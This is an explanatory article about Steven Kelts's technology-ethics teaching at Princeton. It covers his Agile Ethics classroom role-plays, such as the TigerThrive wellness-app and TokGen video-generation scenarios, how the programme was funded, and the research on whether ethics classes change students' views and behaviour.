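# Steven Kelts's Princeton courses on tech ethics and responsible computing

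## What does Steven Kelts teach at Princeton, and to whom?

Steven Kelts is an ethicist and lecturer at Princeton University who teaches the ethics of technology to public policy and computer science students. He teaches his own course, Tech/Ethics, and designs ethics exercises for computer science courses that other people teach. His characteristic exercise is a classroom role-play in which each student plays an assigned member of a company or of a group that the company's product affects. The students make technical decisions together and discover during the session that those decisions have social consequences.

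Princeton University's staff profile, *Steven Kelts*, lists him as a lecturer in the School of Public and International Affairs and in computer science, and as the lead of Integrated Ethics, an initiative that places ethics exercises inside computer science courses. He also works in the Center for Information Technology Policy, where computer scientists and policy researchers study digital technology together. The computer science title seems recent, since Princeton Alumni Weekly's report on his teaching in the fall of 2023 described him as a lecturer at the school of public affairs and at the Center for Human Values, the university's home for ethics. He studies how to measure whether ethics teaching works on computing students, and what is peculiar about acting ethically in technology firms. Outside Princeton, he has advised the Responsible A.I. Institute and served as a director of All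 Tech Is Human, a non-profit.

Kelts takes much of his vocabulary from the software industry. Agile is a family of software development methods in which a team of engineers, designers and a product manager builds a small working piece of a product, checks how it does, revises the plan and starts again. Under older methods, a team writes a full specification and builds to it for months before delivering anything. Each Agile cycle is called a sprint, and Kelts uses the same word for a round of his role-plays. He calls his programme of role-plays Agile Ethics, and its home page, Princeton University's *Agile Ethics*, presents them as fast workshops for teams of students. The role-plays are used in several courses and events, but Agile Ethics is not itself a course that students can enrol in, although the podcast host Kimberly Nevala introduced it as one in Pondering AI's *Ethics for Engineers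 with Steven Kelts*.

"Precept" is Princeton's term for the small discussion class that goes with a lecture course. A student might attend two lectures and one precept a week. Some of Kelts's work in other people's courses takes place in precepts.

### Tech/Ethics

Tech/Ethics has run under two course codes. Princeton CITP's *Spring 2024*, a record of courses from the Center for Information Technology Policy, lists it as SPI 365, a public affairs course, in spring 2023 and as FRS 128, a freshman seminar, in spring 2024. It then returned to SPI 365, and appears under that code and Kelts's name in Princeton CDH's *Check Out Our Curated Fall 2024 Course List (Undergrad Edition)!* (2024) and *Check Out Our Curated Fall 2026 Course List!* (2026). The Center for Digital Humanities lists only a selection of courses on technology and culture each term, so Kelts may have taught the course in other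 terms as well.

The two course codes imply different audiences. A freshman seminar is a small class for first-year students, most of whom have not yet chosen a major. SPI 365 is an undergraduate course at a school that trains people for government and public service. Neither would naturally draw a class of programmers, so Tech/Ethics is the part of Kelts's teaching furthest from the computer science department.

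Neither Kelts nor the university seems to have put a syllabus online, and the readings, assignments and enrolment are not public. Kelts and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applied together for a grant in 2023, and their *Application for Mozilla Responsible Computing Challenge* mentions that the first Agile Ethics role-plays were then in use in Tech/Ethics. The role-plays led students to discuss whether the federal government should regulate the design process itself, roughly as it regulates financial audits. This is a policy student's question, and engineers playing the same game might instead ask what they should have built. Narayanan and Kelts saw the policy discussion as a benefit in its own right, because future policymakers would learn how technology companies work and where a rule might work.

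The course also counts toward Princeton's undergraduate minor in Technology and Society (formerly a certificate). For students who graduated in 2025 and 2026, Princeton CITP required two technology courses and two "societal" ones, and Tech/Ethics, under either code, counted as societal. The newer rules drop that division and have students choose three courses that mix the technical with the social. They also take a core course and further courses outside their own field, and complete a final project. Princeton Keller Center's *Technology and Society Courses* includes SPI 365 among the options for those three courses, but no longer includes the freshman seminar.

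### Inside other people's courses

Kelts reaches computer science students mostly as a guest. Schwarz (2025) reports in *Learning to use computing skills, ethically*, an article for the university's computer science department, that by April 2025 Kelts had designed ethics material for about a dozen computer science courses over four years. Princeton offers dozens of computer science courses every semester, so a student could easily take all the courses for a degree and meet Kelts once or not at all.

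This work is called Integrated Ethics. Kelts told Schwarz that its purpose is "teaching students to put computing skills to socially constructive uses," not bringing philosophy into the computer science classroom. Universities disagree about how to teach computing ethics. Some have set up separate lecture courses, and others have added an ethics lecture to a technical course. For a professor with a full syllabus, either is simpler than integrating ethics into the technical work, which Kelts offers to do for them. For many courses, he designs and runs a role-play. For others, he finds material on ethics that the professor can use in short assignments and practice sets. In courses where students build their own projects, he sometimes meets them individually and takes them through an ethical impact assessment of the proposal, a review of whom the product could affect and how.

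Kelts has contributed most visibly to COS 350, Ethics of Computing, though he has not been its instructor. It is a computer science department course, separate from Tech/Ethics but easily confused with it. Narayanan started it in the fall of 2023 after noticing that no computer science course at Princeton covered computing ethics broadly. About 100 students took it. Narayanan told Princeton Alumni Weekly that about 80 per cent of the course applied ethical principles to particular systems and the rest covered the principles themselves.

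For the first assignment, students had to train a machine learning algorithm, a program that learns to make predictions from past examples, to be as accurate as possible while discriminating as little as possible. These aims can conflict because past examples often reflect past discrimination, so a program that reproduces them closely will score well on accuracy but treat some group badly. Students did later problem sets in small groups, on topics such as automated decisions and targeted social media content. There was no midterm. For the final, each student chose a case and analyzed it both technically and morally.

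The course web page, Princeton University's *COS 350*, lists two 80-minute lectures a week and four precepts. The main reading for the opening module is a textbook on fairness and machine learning that Narayanan wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. Students could use AI tools for the assignments and the final if they submitted an account of which tools they used and how.

Kelts had a small part in the course. In a few of the precepts, he led simulations of technology companies facing an ethical problem, including one about drones. He was not listed among the course staff, who were Narayanan and five teaching assistants. The grant application from earlier that year described a larger plan, in which Narayanan and Kelts would introduce the course together, with Narayanan as lead instructor. Every role-play would match a lecture topic, so that students would learn how a technology works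 and then act out designing it.

In the fall of 2024, Aleksandra Korolova, an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs, took over the course. Kelts contributed a role-play about an app that checks users' photographs for skin cancer. Because ethics is already the subject of every lecture, students come to the role-play knowing the concepts and can practice applying them.

In other courses, Kelts has had less ethics teaching to build on. Andrés Monroy-Hernández, an assistant professor who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, always includes some ethics in his courses because his field does research on people. He usually did this by inviting guest speakers. For one recent introductory course, he had planned two ethics lectures, including one by a blind Google researcher on artificial intelligence and accessibility. After he met Kelts,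 he kept the lectures and added two sessions for role-plays, bringing the total to four ethics sessions.

The most thorough integration Schwarz describes, which involved no role-play, was in a summer 2024 introductory course for students with no background in computer science. Marcel Dall'Agnol, a member of the department's teaching faculty, co-taught the course. It had to cover mathematics and coding, and he had considered giving ethics a single guest lecture. Kelts worked with him on a lecture, a set of case studies for the precepts, and a technical assignment on confidentiality and privacy.

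The assignment was to anonymize a data set, which means changing it so that nobody can identify the people in it. Deleting the names is not enough, because a date of birth, postcode and sex together often identify one person. A careful student will want to delete those as well or make them less precise, but each deletion removes information that a legitimate user might need. The students argued at length about how much to remove, which is both an ethical and a technical question, and they had to answer it to finish the exercise. The case studies were also designed to have no single correct answer, which Dall'Agnol remarked is unusual in computer science.

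The choice to teach beginners was deliberate. Dall'Agnol thinks it makes no sense to spend years teaching students to build things but wait until halfway through to ask them what those things might do.

Kelts also works with students outside his courses. From September 2025 he led a weekly tea for undergraduates as part of Integrated Ethics, with debates on real cases, outside speakers and career advice. Princeton University's *Tech Ethics Action* (2025) advertised it as an event students could join late or leave early. He also led an initiative on AI ethics under GradFutures, the Graduate School's professional development programme. The initiative, which won him a university-wide award, encouraged doctoral students in every discipline to apply their expertise to technology ethics, in universities or in companies.

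### How the programme began, and who paid for it

Kelts turned to technology ethics around 2018, inspired, he has said, by colleagues who were running the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics. That project brought together the university's computer scientists, philosophers and public policy scholars to study how AI and society shape each other. He later developed the role-plays with people he knew in the technology industry and with Princeton's Council on Science and Technology, which promotes scientific literacy across the university.

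The Council gave him a seed grant for Agile Ethics and later a second. In the autumn of 2022 it also hosted some of the first sessions, outside any course. Princeton University's *News Media*, the programme's announcements page, lists role-plays about a mental health app, a video-generation app and the cybersecurity of open-source software. Technology professionals came to campus for the pilot to describe their own experience. Narayanan and Kelts wanted them there because students intent on marketable skills do not always see why ethics should concern them, and are readier to listen to someone who holds the kind of job they want.

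A Google seed grant funded a different branch of the work, which was to take the findings into companies and, in particular, to study how engineers on Agile teams use and misuse utilitarian logic, the habit of judging a choice by the sum of its good and bad results.

Narayanan and Kelts applied to Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, for $100,000 to make all this much bigger. The application is undated, but it refers to COS 350 as a course for "this fall", which places it before the fall of 2023, and the Agile Ethics site posted a notice of it on 11 April of that year. The largest item, $40,000, was for an app that would let students play on their phones or remotely. The rest would have gone to student assistants, a summer salary for Kelts, visits by industry professionals, an event with All Tech Is Human, miscellaneous expenses and the university's overheads.

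In return they promised more than twenty role-plays on different technologies, free for anyone to use. At Princeton they hoped to use them in three large technical courses: COS 226 on algorithms and data structures, COS 324 on machine learning, and COS 432 on information security. Outside Princeton they planned to work with AI4ALL, a non-profit that introduces high school students, especially girls and minority students, to artificial intelligence. Undergraduates would have learned to run the role-plays for these students.

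Mozilla does not appear to have funded the application. Mozilla (2023) announced fifteen American awards that October, worth $2,225,000 in all, and none went to Princeton. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge* also lists no Princeton entry among its past and present winners. The app, the twenty role-plays and the three technical courses are therefore best read as what Kelts and Narayanan hoped for in 2023. The ambition for a portable product did outlast the application for a while. In a notice for an event that was later cancelled, the Princeton Keller Center promised role-plays that would plug into any computing course in the world. By 2025 Kelts was taking a slower approach. He told Schwarz that every class is different, and he was tailoring the exercises to the courses one professor at a time.

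## What happens in one of his classroom role-plays?

Kelts adapts his role-plays to the course, but the scripts he has published share the same structure. Students play a product team at a fictional technology company. In each of four sprints, they read a few paragraphs of the story, debate a decision the company has to make, and vote. The problems they face in the last sprint result mostly from what the company did earlier.

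### Roles, votes and points

The Agile Ethics character sheets for TigerThrive, a role-play about a campus wellness app, describe eight employees. Each sheet has a public part, about the character's job and background, and a part marked private. The private part gives the position the student must argue in one sprint and the character's personal reasons for it, such as an upcoming performance review, a family history or a debt.

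The characters form four pairs of opponents, one for each sprint. In the first, the product owner, who keeps the team's work moving, argues against the quality assurance tester, who checks each version for faults. In the second, the business analyst, who deals with the customer, faces the user experience designer, who looks at the product from the user's side. An engineer faces the chief risk officer in the third sprint, and a veteran engineer faces the chief executive in the fourth. The Agile Ethics sheets for TigerSafe, a role-play about monitoring software, list the same eight jobs in the same order.

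According to an outline on the Agile Ethics site, students in a sprint vote on a question, discuss it, then vote again. In most sprints they also vote on which of the two opponents made the better case, and the winner earns a point. A student can vote for a fast launch and still name the cautious tester as the better advocate. The TigerThrive script calls the vote on the question the "Team Decision" and the vote on the opponents the "Stakeholder Choice", which it presents as a performance review or a promotion.

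Some students play stakeholders (people with an interest in what the company does) from outside the product team: board members, technology writers, and users. The script for TokGen, a role-play about a video-generation app, has the fullest rules for them. Each group posts its arguments on Miro, an online whiteboard, and scores if at least one of the other two groups agrees with it. Board members argue from the company's interests, writers compose headlines predicting how the story will develop, and users have to predict precisely how the product will affect them or other people.

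In some sprints, a group can score only by defending an assigned position. In the third sprint, for example, the students playing TokGen's users earn their point by persuading another group that the company should share its user data with the university. These users have come to like the product and fear losing access to it. A student who cares about privacy may therefore spend the sprint arguing against privacy.

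A computer system keeps score, and one student wins at the end. Kelts told Pondering AI that the only prize is applause. In the grant application on Princeton University's website, he and Narayanan compared the scoring to the board game Clue and explained that it reinforces the incentives in the character descriptions. Students earn points for persuasion, so they can score by making a strong case for a harmful decision.

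### TigerThrive, sprint by sprint

In the Agile Ethics script, a university hopes to spot unhealthy habits among its students with an app called TigerThrive. The app asks them about exercise, sleep, studying and social life, and gives them "Paw Points" for answering often. Too few students use it, so the university brings in Accountabilify, a company that has made fitness apps popular by letting users form teams. The university pays Accountabilify for every user it adds. The students in the class play Accountabilify's staff.

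The company first proposes social features that would let users have profiles, follow friends, and tag them in group exercise. The team has to decide whether to urge the university to add these now or to let the app grow at its current pace. Waiting would give the staff time to study how students might use the features and what the university might do with the data.

By the second sprint the university has added the features and many more students have joined, but the app's predictions are poor. It told one exhausted new user to go for a run, and the student collapsed. It flagged another student as a mental health concern when the student was only anxious after watching a television drama. Some engineers want to collect data from other apps on students' phones, such as Apple Health and Fitbit, with the students' permission. A machine learning algorithm would compare this data with health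 data that Accountabilify bought from Apple and gathered from users of its own diet and running apps. Other engineers doubt that fitness data can predict mental health, and ask who will keep the data safe.

The university takes the data, and the predictions improve so much that the campus police want to use them. Someone has committed a crime, and the police ask Accountabilify to predict possible culprits from students' locations, heart rates, recent activity and friends' activity. The algorithm was not designed for this, and the third decision is whether to comply or delay.

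In the fourth sprint, the team learns that the company's board has given the police full, continuing access. The app overestimates the likelihood of mental health problems among minority and international students, and the police have been investigating students based on its predictions. They have removed one international student from campus because of a false prediction about her mental health, an error compounded by false predictions about her international friends. The team must decide whether to turn off the social features, which would lose the company users and short-term profit, or keep them and manage the risk over time.

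All three earlier decisions contributed to this. The commercial health data came mostly from white, Western users of digital health devices, so the algorithm had few examples of anyone else's ordinary behaviour and was more likely to misread it. The social features recorded who was friends with whom. Because the algorithm had detected that friends often act and think alike, a mistake about one student could raise the estimates for that student's friends. These errors compound if international students befriend each other. With police access, a bad estimate then led to an investigation.

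In the outline, the first sprint is about technical debt, the extra work a quick solution creates later. The second is about function creep, in which a product gradually does more than its makers planned, and the third is about "use creep", in which people use it in ways its makers did not intend. The fourth involves all three problems.

The team's final vote has only two options, which don't address the whole problem. Turning off the social features would stop errors from spreading between friends, but the health data would still be skewed and the police would still have access. A student who notices this can raise it in the discussion.

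Kelts told Pondering AI that the early choices seem merely technical to the students, which is only partly true of TigerThrive. The first sprint mentions students' privacy, and the second explicitly raises the question of whether it is ethical to collect such detailed personal data. The early sprints don't mention the harm that eventually occurs, so a team could discuss privacy thoughtfully without ever asking whose bodies the health data describes.

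The student playing Daria, the user experience designer, can score in the second sprint. Daria grew up in Croatia, went to high school in Silicon Valley, and once used customer data to make people spend longer on an app, but later wrote about regretting that work. The student is privately instructed to argue against adding the health data because it could distort the predictions. Daria is also a champion runner who believes in social media and loves the company's running app, so the student cannot simply play someone who opposes technology.

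Chidi, a business analyst and former management consultant, argues for the data. Chidi's private notes describe mental health difficulties at this same university, which its health services handled badly, and Chidi wants the app to work for students in that position. Both characters want to protect students, but they disagree about whether more data will make the predictions better or worse, and the team doesn't have the evidence to settle that.

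Suppose Daria argues well, but most of the team still votes for the data because a student has just collapsed and something has to change. Daria can still win the point. Chidi can also win it if the team rejects the data for its own reasons but thinks Chidi spoke better. Daria's warning proves correct two sprints later, but that doesn't change the score.

### TokGen and the price of shares

TokGen makes short videos from written prompts. Its engineers trained it on millions of popular TikTok videos and their comments to match the words of a prompt to the images people associate with them. A university pays the company per video to make the university's image "cooler" for applicants.

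The team first chooses between filtering students' prompts and recording who made each video. The company opens the tool to all students and records their identities. It then trains the model on students' public Instagram posts, because the videos do not look like the campus. The videos become realistic enough for students to make convincing fakes of each other, and one student nearly loses a job offer over a fake video that shows them stealing while drunk. The university demands the identity records to find out who is responsible.

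While the team is still considering this, a newspaper reports that most of the videos show white students and that many sexualize women. The university wants TokGen to filter the training data so that it has fewer images of women and more of non-white people. Some engineers would rather leave the data alone and choose less biased videos from the twenty or so variants the model makes for each prompt.

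The Agile Ethics character sheets for TokGen give the two main advocates a financial reason for their technical opinions. Hadley, the chief executive, has credit card debt, owes more on a house than it is worth, and cannot pay the children's college tuition. TokGen will go public next year, when Hadley's shares vest and Hadley can sell them. Hadley needs a high share price then, and so argues for filtering the training data, which is quick. According to the private notes, a short-term fix will only be a "band-aid".

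Gaayatri, a veteran engineer, also has children to put through college, but the first will start in three years, when Gaayatri's shares fully vest. If the bias returns before then, the company's reputation and the shares may not recover. Gaayatri therefore argues for filtering the results, which is harder but should last.

Neither character's private notes on this sprint give fairness as the reason. Gaayatri's proposal is more durable partly because Gaayatri gets paid later. The rest of the team hears two arguments about filters and can't know that the disagreement is also about when the two characters get paid, unless the players reveal their notes. The last sprint in TigerThrive has the same setup. The chief executive can sell shares next year and wants to keep the social features, while the veteran engineer has to wait three years and wants to turn them off.

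TokGen's ending favours the engineer. The company filters the training data, and the model, with fewer images of women to learn from, stops showing women as students. It shows students of colour more often, but often in situations that imply they are less welcome, because the comments it learned from were still biased. The script's next question for the class is what went wrong in the design process. Part of the problem was outside the students' control, because the company had trained its model on those comments before the first sprint.

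*Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations* (Kelts and Sharma, 2024) describes a role-play for professionals that Kelts and Chinmayi Sharma ran in April 2024 at Fordham Law School, where Sharma teaches. Engineers, lawyers, journalists and officials played the staff of a phone company that was building an AI assistant, each in an unfamiliar job. Participants reported that the incentives attached to their roles influenced their decisions, and that even a job title alone had an effect. These are their own impressions, and there was no comparison group.

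In the same session, some participants fell out of character. When someone with real authority, such as a lawyer, stated a legal position, the discussion often stopped and others deferred. One participant suggested giving each player two cards, one to silence the loudest voices and one to keep a debate open. In an undergraduate class, a confident computer science major could affect policy students in much the same way as the lawyer did.

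### Other scenarios

In the skin cancer role-play, students play the chief executive, software developer, general counsel, user experience designer and product manager of a company with an almost finished app. The app advises users whether to see a doctor, but the company discovers that it detects cancer less well in people over 65 and people with darker skin. Schwarz reports that the students could launch it anyway and perhaps save thousands of lives, delay it and train the algorithm on more diverse images, or scrap it because false reassurance would harm some users and could worsen inequality. Kelts based the case on a real algorithm from a major technology company. In Schwarz's account, the students learn of the bias at the start, so the exercise is mainly about how to respond to a known problem, whereas TigerThrive's players have to anticipate one.

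In the drone scenario that Princeton Alumni Weekly describes, Ukrainians use drones that a company designed to detect traffic to track and attack Russian troops. The company didn't plan for this use, though many people would think Ukraine was entitled to it, and the company has to decide what it owes to whom.

*Rideshare Roleplay*, which Kelts wrote with Varun Rao, puts students inside Stryped, a rideshare company that keeps looking for new ways to steer its drivers. It raises fares temporarily in busy areas, then offers selected drivers personalised prizes for working at certain times and places. It next adds a feature modelled on dating apps, which shows the same ride to several drivers at different fares and gives it to whoever accepts the lowest fare. Drivers find their pay unpredictable and falling. After New York City sets a minimum wage for drivers, the company starts locking them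 out of the app at random when business is slow.

After another fight over the company's power to remove drivers, an epilogue called "Sprint Zero" describes a lost lawsuit, a new $5 fee and a 45 per cent fall in ridership. Some drivers say they earn more, but most say they do not, because there are far fewer rides. The city then softens its rules. This script gives policy students more to argue about than the other published ones, because the regulation has drawbacks too.

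In TigerSafe, a company scans a university's shared documents and chats for harassment. The Agile Ethics script begins with an ordinary software fault. The team can write its own repair or use a free open-source module (code that anyone may copy) that has unfixed bugs and no recent updates. The company chooses the module. It later adds image scanning and extends that to illegal material after Congress changes the law. Then hackers who had planted malicious code in the module break into the university's servers and demand $5 million within 72 hours. Of all the scenarios, this one has the clearest link between a small technical choice and a serious harm.

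### Do the students' votes change the story?

The team's votes mostly do not change what happens next. The published TigerThrive script has a single continuation after each vote, though an instructor could improvise others. If the team decides to grow slowly, the next sprint still opens with the university adding the social features. If it rejects the health data, the university still takes it, and if it refuses to give the police access, the board grants it anyway.

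The fiction partly explains this. Accountabilify's staff only advise the university, and the board outranks them. In the rideshare script, the chief executive twice picks the next step, once despite the team's reservations. Kelts told Pondering AI that a chief executive can overturn the team's decision in some of the games, and that students need to learn to keep pushing anyway. TigerSafe is harder to defend this way, because its third sprint opens with the team itself having chosen image scanning, and students who voted against it have to accept that choice.

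In *Simulating Interdisciplinary Ethics in the Engineering Business through an AI Startup Game* (2026), Trystan Goetze, who teaches engineering ethics at Cornell University, objects that the field's conventional written case studies are static. Goetze compares analysing one to a dissection, in which students may learn a good deal but the specimen does not react to them. Kelts's role-plays avoid part of this objection because the other players respond and the situation keeps changing, although the plot, like that of a written case, does not change in response to what students do.

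The fixed script also qualifies something Kelts told Pondering AI, that students generally face a new consequence whatever action they took. A new problem does always arrive, but if a team voted for a different action, the problem results from what the company in the script did. Kelts also said that players can look back at their scores and see whether their choice in the second sprint caused the later harm. Because the script is fixed, they can learn only whether they supported the choice that caused it.

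Goetze's own game, set at an AI startup, responds more to players' choices. A group picks one of two options and rolls two dice, and the total determines whether it reads a good or a bad outcome for that option. In the last of three stages, the group faces different protesters depending on its earlier choices and luck. But on an ordinary roll the chance of a bad outcome is 15 in 36 whichever option the group picked, so careful reasoning does not improve its odds. Goetze concedes that the game is still closer to a script than to open improvisation.

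If the plot branched two ways at every vote, TigerThrive would need two versions of the second sprint, four of the third and eight of the fourth, making fifteen texts instead of four. Many of the character sheets would also need rewriting to match. A team that refused both the social features and the health data would never encounter the bias that the last sprint is about. A fixed plot brings every group to the same problem, which they can then discuss together.

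The drawback is that students may conclude that their objections make no difference. At Fordham, Kelts and Sharma saw participants become disillusioned when their recommendations didn't change the story. The two thought this was true to corporate life, where people who go unheard stop speaking up, but students could learn the same habit from the exercise.

TigerSafe has a partial remedy. Its script ends when the team decides whether to pay the hackers, but a note to instructors suggests an optional fifth sprint that would tell students the result of their actual choice and ask them to reflect on it. An instructor would have to write only two endings, because no later sprint depends on the choice.

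## Why does he use role-plays instead of lectures and well-known scandals?

Kelts had taught ethics for 18 years when Ashley Casovan, then at the Responsible AI Institute, asked him how he makes people ethical. He told her that he didn't, and that an ethics professor teaches people how to argue, not how to behave. When he described the exchange to Pondering AI about five years later, the answer embarrassed him, mostly because he thought it was true. He had since read psychology, sociology and business-school research on what helps people act ethically at work, and had concluded that the reasoning he had always taught was only a tiny part of it.

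He also came to distrust the agreement he saw in classrooms, which he calls an "affirmation illusion". Students who get into a university are good at working out what a teacher thinks. When a professor condemns a technology, they follow the logic and repeat the judgement. The professor takes this for conviction, but Kelts thinks the students' own opinions and behaviour may not have changed.

He sees something similar among professionals who work on responsible technology. A speaker describes what Instagram's recommendations and endless scrolling do to teenage girls, and everyone nods. Kelts thinks such stories help a community to form and that students should know the history, but the stories don't show anyone how to spot the next problem before a product launches. He challenges the people nodding to explain how they would have prevented the harm knowing only what the developers knew at the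 time. He also complained to Schwarz that computing "horror stories" don't teach students what the programmers should have done differently.

### Four stages and a hot dog

Kelts organises his alternative around the psychologist James Rest's 1986 model, which divides an ethical decision into four stages: awareness, judgement, intent and behaviour. He explains the stages to students with a story about buying a hot dog from a New York street cart and absent-mindedly walking off with the $5 still in your pocket.

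Awareness is realising that the vendor is missing his money and that you could go back or keep walking. Judgement comes next, when you decide whether keeping the money would be wrong. You might decide by thinking about the harm to the vendor, fairness in markets, or the police. You may judge that you ought to pay and still not form the intent to do it, because you are late for an appointment. Even if you do turn around, you may meet a lunchtime crowd coming the other way and give up, which is a failure of behaviour.

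Kelts says people make most everyday ethical decisions by intuition, without going through these stages. The stages matter when a situation doesn't fit the usual pattern and someone has to notice that.

Narayanan and Kelts aimed the role-plays at moral awareness, which means noticing that a situation raises an ethical question. Ethics lectures mostly address judgement. In the grant application on Princeton University's website, the two argued that theories of moral reasoning can help only after a person has recognised a dilemma. Case studies of famous scandals have a similar limitation, because students know from the start that something went wrong. Narayanan and Kelts also worried that cases whose descriptions identify the ethical problem could make students overconfident.

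Kelts and three psychologists develop this distinction in a later paper, *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025). They argue that judging a known action and its consequences is a different skill from anticipating how one leads to the other. Their example is Aza Raskin, the designer credited with inventing infinite scroll, who has said that its effects were unforeseen. A student who can explain in an essay why infinite scroll is manipulative might still have built it without foreseeing those effects.

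Kelts has come to claim more for the role-plays. In the application, he said they dealt with awareness, while ethics instruction took students through the other three stages. On the podcast, he said that students also practise judgement when they work through their disagreements, and that they learn to form an intent despite pressure from money and from superiors. He also said that people need very little lecturing to go through all four stages.

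His example was Google's Moral Imagination workshops, where engineers read very short explanations of ideas such as duty and harm, then make quite sophisticated arguments of their own. Engineers working on software that responds to emotions had to argue for using an orb that makes everyone happy, speaking for the alien who brought it.

Kelts still teaches with lectures and scandals. The technology ethics course that Foster-Hanson and colleagues studied taught philosophical theories and cases of social harm alongside the Agile Ethics role-plays.

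### What stops people at work

Kelts thinks companies can block any of the four stages, even when everyone involved means well. Awareness suffers when information stays with one person or team. Suppose one engineer picks a data set with few older patients, and another picks a loss function (the measure of error that a model learns to reduce) that counts only average error. The model can then do badly on older patients with almost no effect on its average error. Either engineer might notice the danger if they knew about both choices.

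Deferring to others can keep employees from using their own judgement. A manager may tell the team there is no point in discussing a decision because the ethics review board makes decisions of that kind. Kelts says employees in this position may also stop looking for problems, since finding them is now someone else's job.

Money often undermines people's intent to act. An employee who has concluded that a product is harmful may care more about stock options that are about to vest than about raising the alarm. Even if a team does decide to act, the chief executive may reverse the decision.

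Kelts thinks engineers can often see a problem sooner than review boards can, though he doesn't want to abolish the boards. Engineers choose the data, and they may hear directly from researchers how people are likely to use the product. He also thinks they fix problems better when they understand them. If a manager asks only for a technical fix and supplies a metric, the team will probably find the quickest way to satisfy the metric. If the engineers have argued about why an outcome is bad and come to agree that it is, they may notice several other things that need to change.

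He doesn't hold engineers responsible for everything that happens to a product, which he thinks would burn them out. He compares them to a gun maker with no moral objection to guns, who may believe that only the user is responsible for a shooting but would still fit a safety catch and use decent metal. Similarly, an engineer who can't see how another team is handling a problem can at least raise the concern and ask to know more.

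For *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic*, Tran and Fiesler (2024) held focus groups with 29 computing students doing group projects at the University of Colorado Boulder. Participants doubted that software engineers could stop a company from releasing an unethical product. One pointed out that project managers, other engineers and senior executives would all have a say. Tran and Fiesler argue that ethical awareness alone is unlikely to prepare students for incentives and power at work. This supports Kelts's decision to include both in his role-plays, but it also casts doubt on his hope that companies will improve if engineers notice more ethical problems.

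### Can an ordinary ethics class change people?

Kelts told Pondering AI that multiple studies show students' judgements staying the same outside the classroom. The study he went on to describe only partly supports this. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who didn't take it. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated how right or wrong they found actions such as eating meat or buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. They also rated their confidence in each judgement, and how far it rested on deliberation and on intuition. All the ratings used seven-point scales, and the main analysis covered twelve controversies.

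The philosophy students changed their views by about a quarter of a point more per controversy than the comparison group did. Relative to that group, their reliance on deliberation rose by 0.58 points and their confidence by 0.34, while their reliance on intuition fell by 0.23. Of these shifts, only the fall in reliance on intuition was associated with a change of view, and the association was small. Greater deliberation was associated with greater confidence.

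Kelts thinks this may mean that students who reasoned more were just finding more sophisticated arguments for what they already believed, in which case teaching ethical reasoning could backfire. Even this tentative reading goes beyond the data. The students only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether their arguments became more sophisticated. If deliberation entrenched opinions, students who deliberated more should also have changed their views less than other students did, and they didn't. Their greater confidence could come from entrenchment, but it could also come from having thought a question through and changed sides.

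Oktar and colleagues suspect that the course's arguments did contribute, by giving students reasons to doubt their first reactions. Kelts's own research also complicates his interpretation, because Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that students who relied more on deliberation showed more moral awareness.

The study also fits poorly with the affirmation illusion. The philosophy instructor kept his views private and disagreed with some of the shifts. Opinion moved most on meat and luxuries, where the students' initial consensus broke up. That would be surprising if they were copying the professor or each other. Still, the students chose to take the course, and the researchers measured only what students said they believed.

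The best evidence on behaviour comes from a study of what students bought for lunch. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students in total. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a short article arguing for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an eleven-minute video. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

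After the discussion, the share of the meat groups' purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the charity groups' share stayed at 52 per cent. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would make no detectable difference, but his two co-authors had expected one. Few if any students became vegetarians, but many seem to have cut down a little, and the effect did not fade over the following weeks. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer reported a similar fall among new students, from 51 to 42 per cent, in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023).

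The first study calls for caution because the researchers could not fully randomise the groups, and vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions about meat. The team's originally planned measure, restaurant vouchers, showed no difference between the groups, though few students redeemed them. The charity lesson may have backfired, because students who took it were less inclined to avoid luxury spending than those who had discussed meat.

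Even so, an ordinary philosophy class can apparently change behaviour, and Kelts's answer to Casovan was too pessimistic. His case for role-plays still holds because choosing an ethical lunch is much easier than acting ethically in software development. The teacher tells students which choice raises the ethical question, they face that choice every day, and they have no manager or stock options to discourage them from ordering the vegetarian dish. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the same students would notice an ethical problem in a data set.

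A study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues supports Kelts's distinction between judgement and behaviour. Students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought only slightly less meat than the others (a correlation of −0.13). The researchers couldn't tell which part of the lesson had worked. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspects that the influence of classmates and teaching assistants mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors think reason may have played a larger part.

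### Is Agile a good setting for ethics?

Alexandra Morrison, a philosopher, and Charles Wallace, a computer scientist, both teach ethics to technical students at Michigan Technological University. They have doubts about Agile, the format Kelts borrows. *Disrupting Assumptions About Technology and Ethics in Engineering and Computing Education*, their paper in Technology and Society, discusses Agile in general, not Kelts's programme. They do like that Agile teams treat their solutions as provisional and meet regularly to review how they have been working.

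But each Agile cycle has to produce something of value to the customer, and only certain people get to write the descriptions of what the customer needs. Teams also learn to shut out "noise", meaning anything that distracts them from building the next feature, even though the noise may be the important part when it comes to ethics.

One of Wallace's students analysed the US Census Bureau's plan to protect privacy by making its published figures slightly inaccurate. The student began with the interests of the government, the public and researchers. Then a classmate mentioned that the bureau had communicated poorly with minority groups, and the harm to those groups became central to the student's analysis. Morrison and Wallace conclude that this kind of critical inquiry "does not sit well with a process of incremental refinement".

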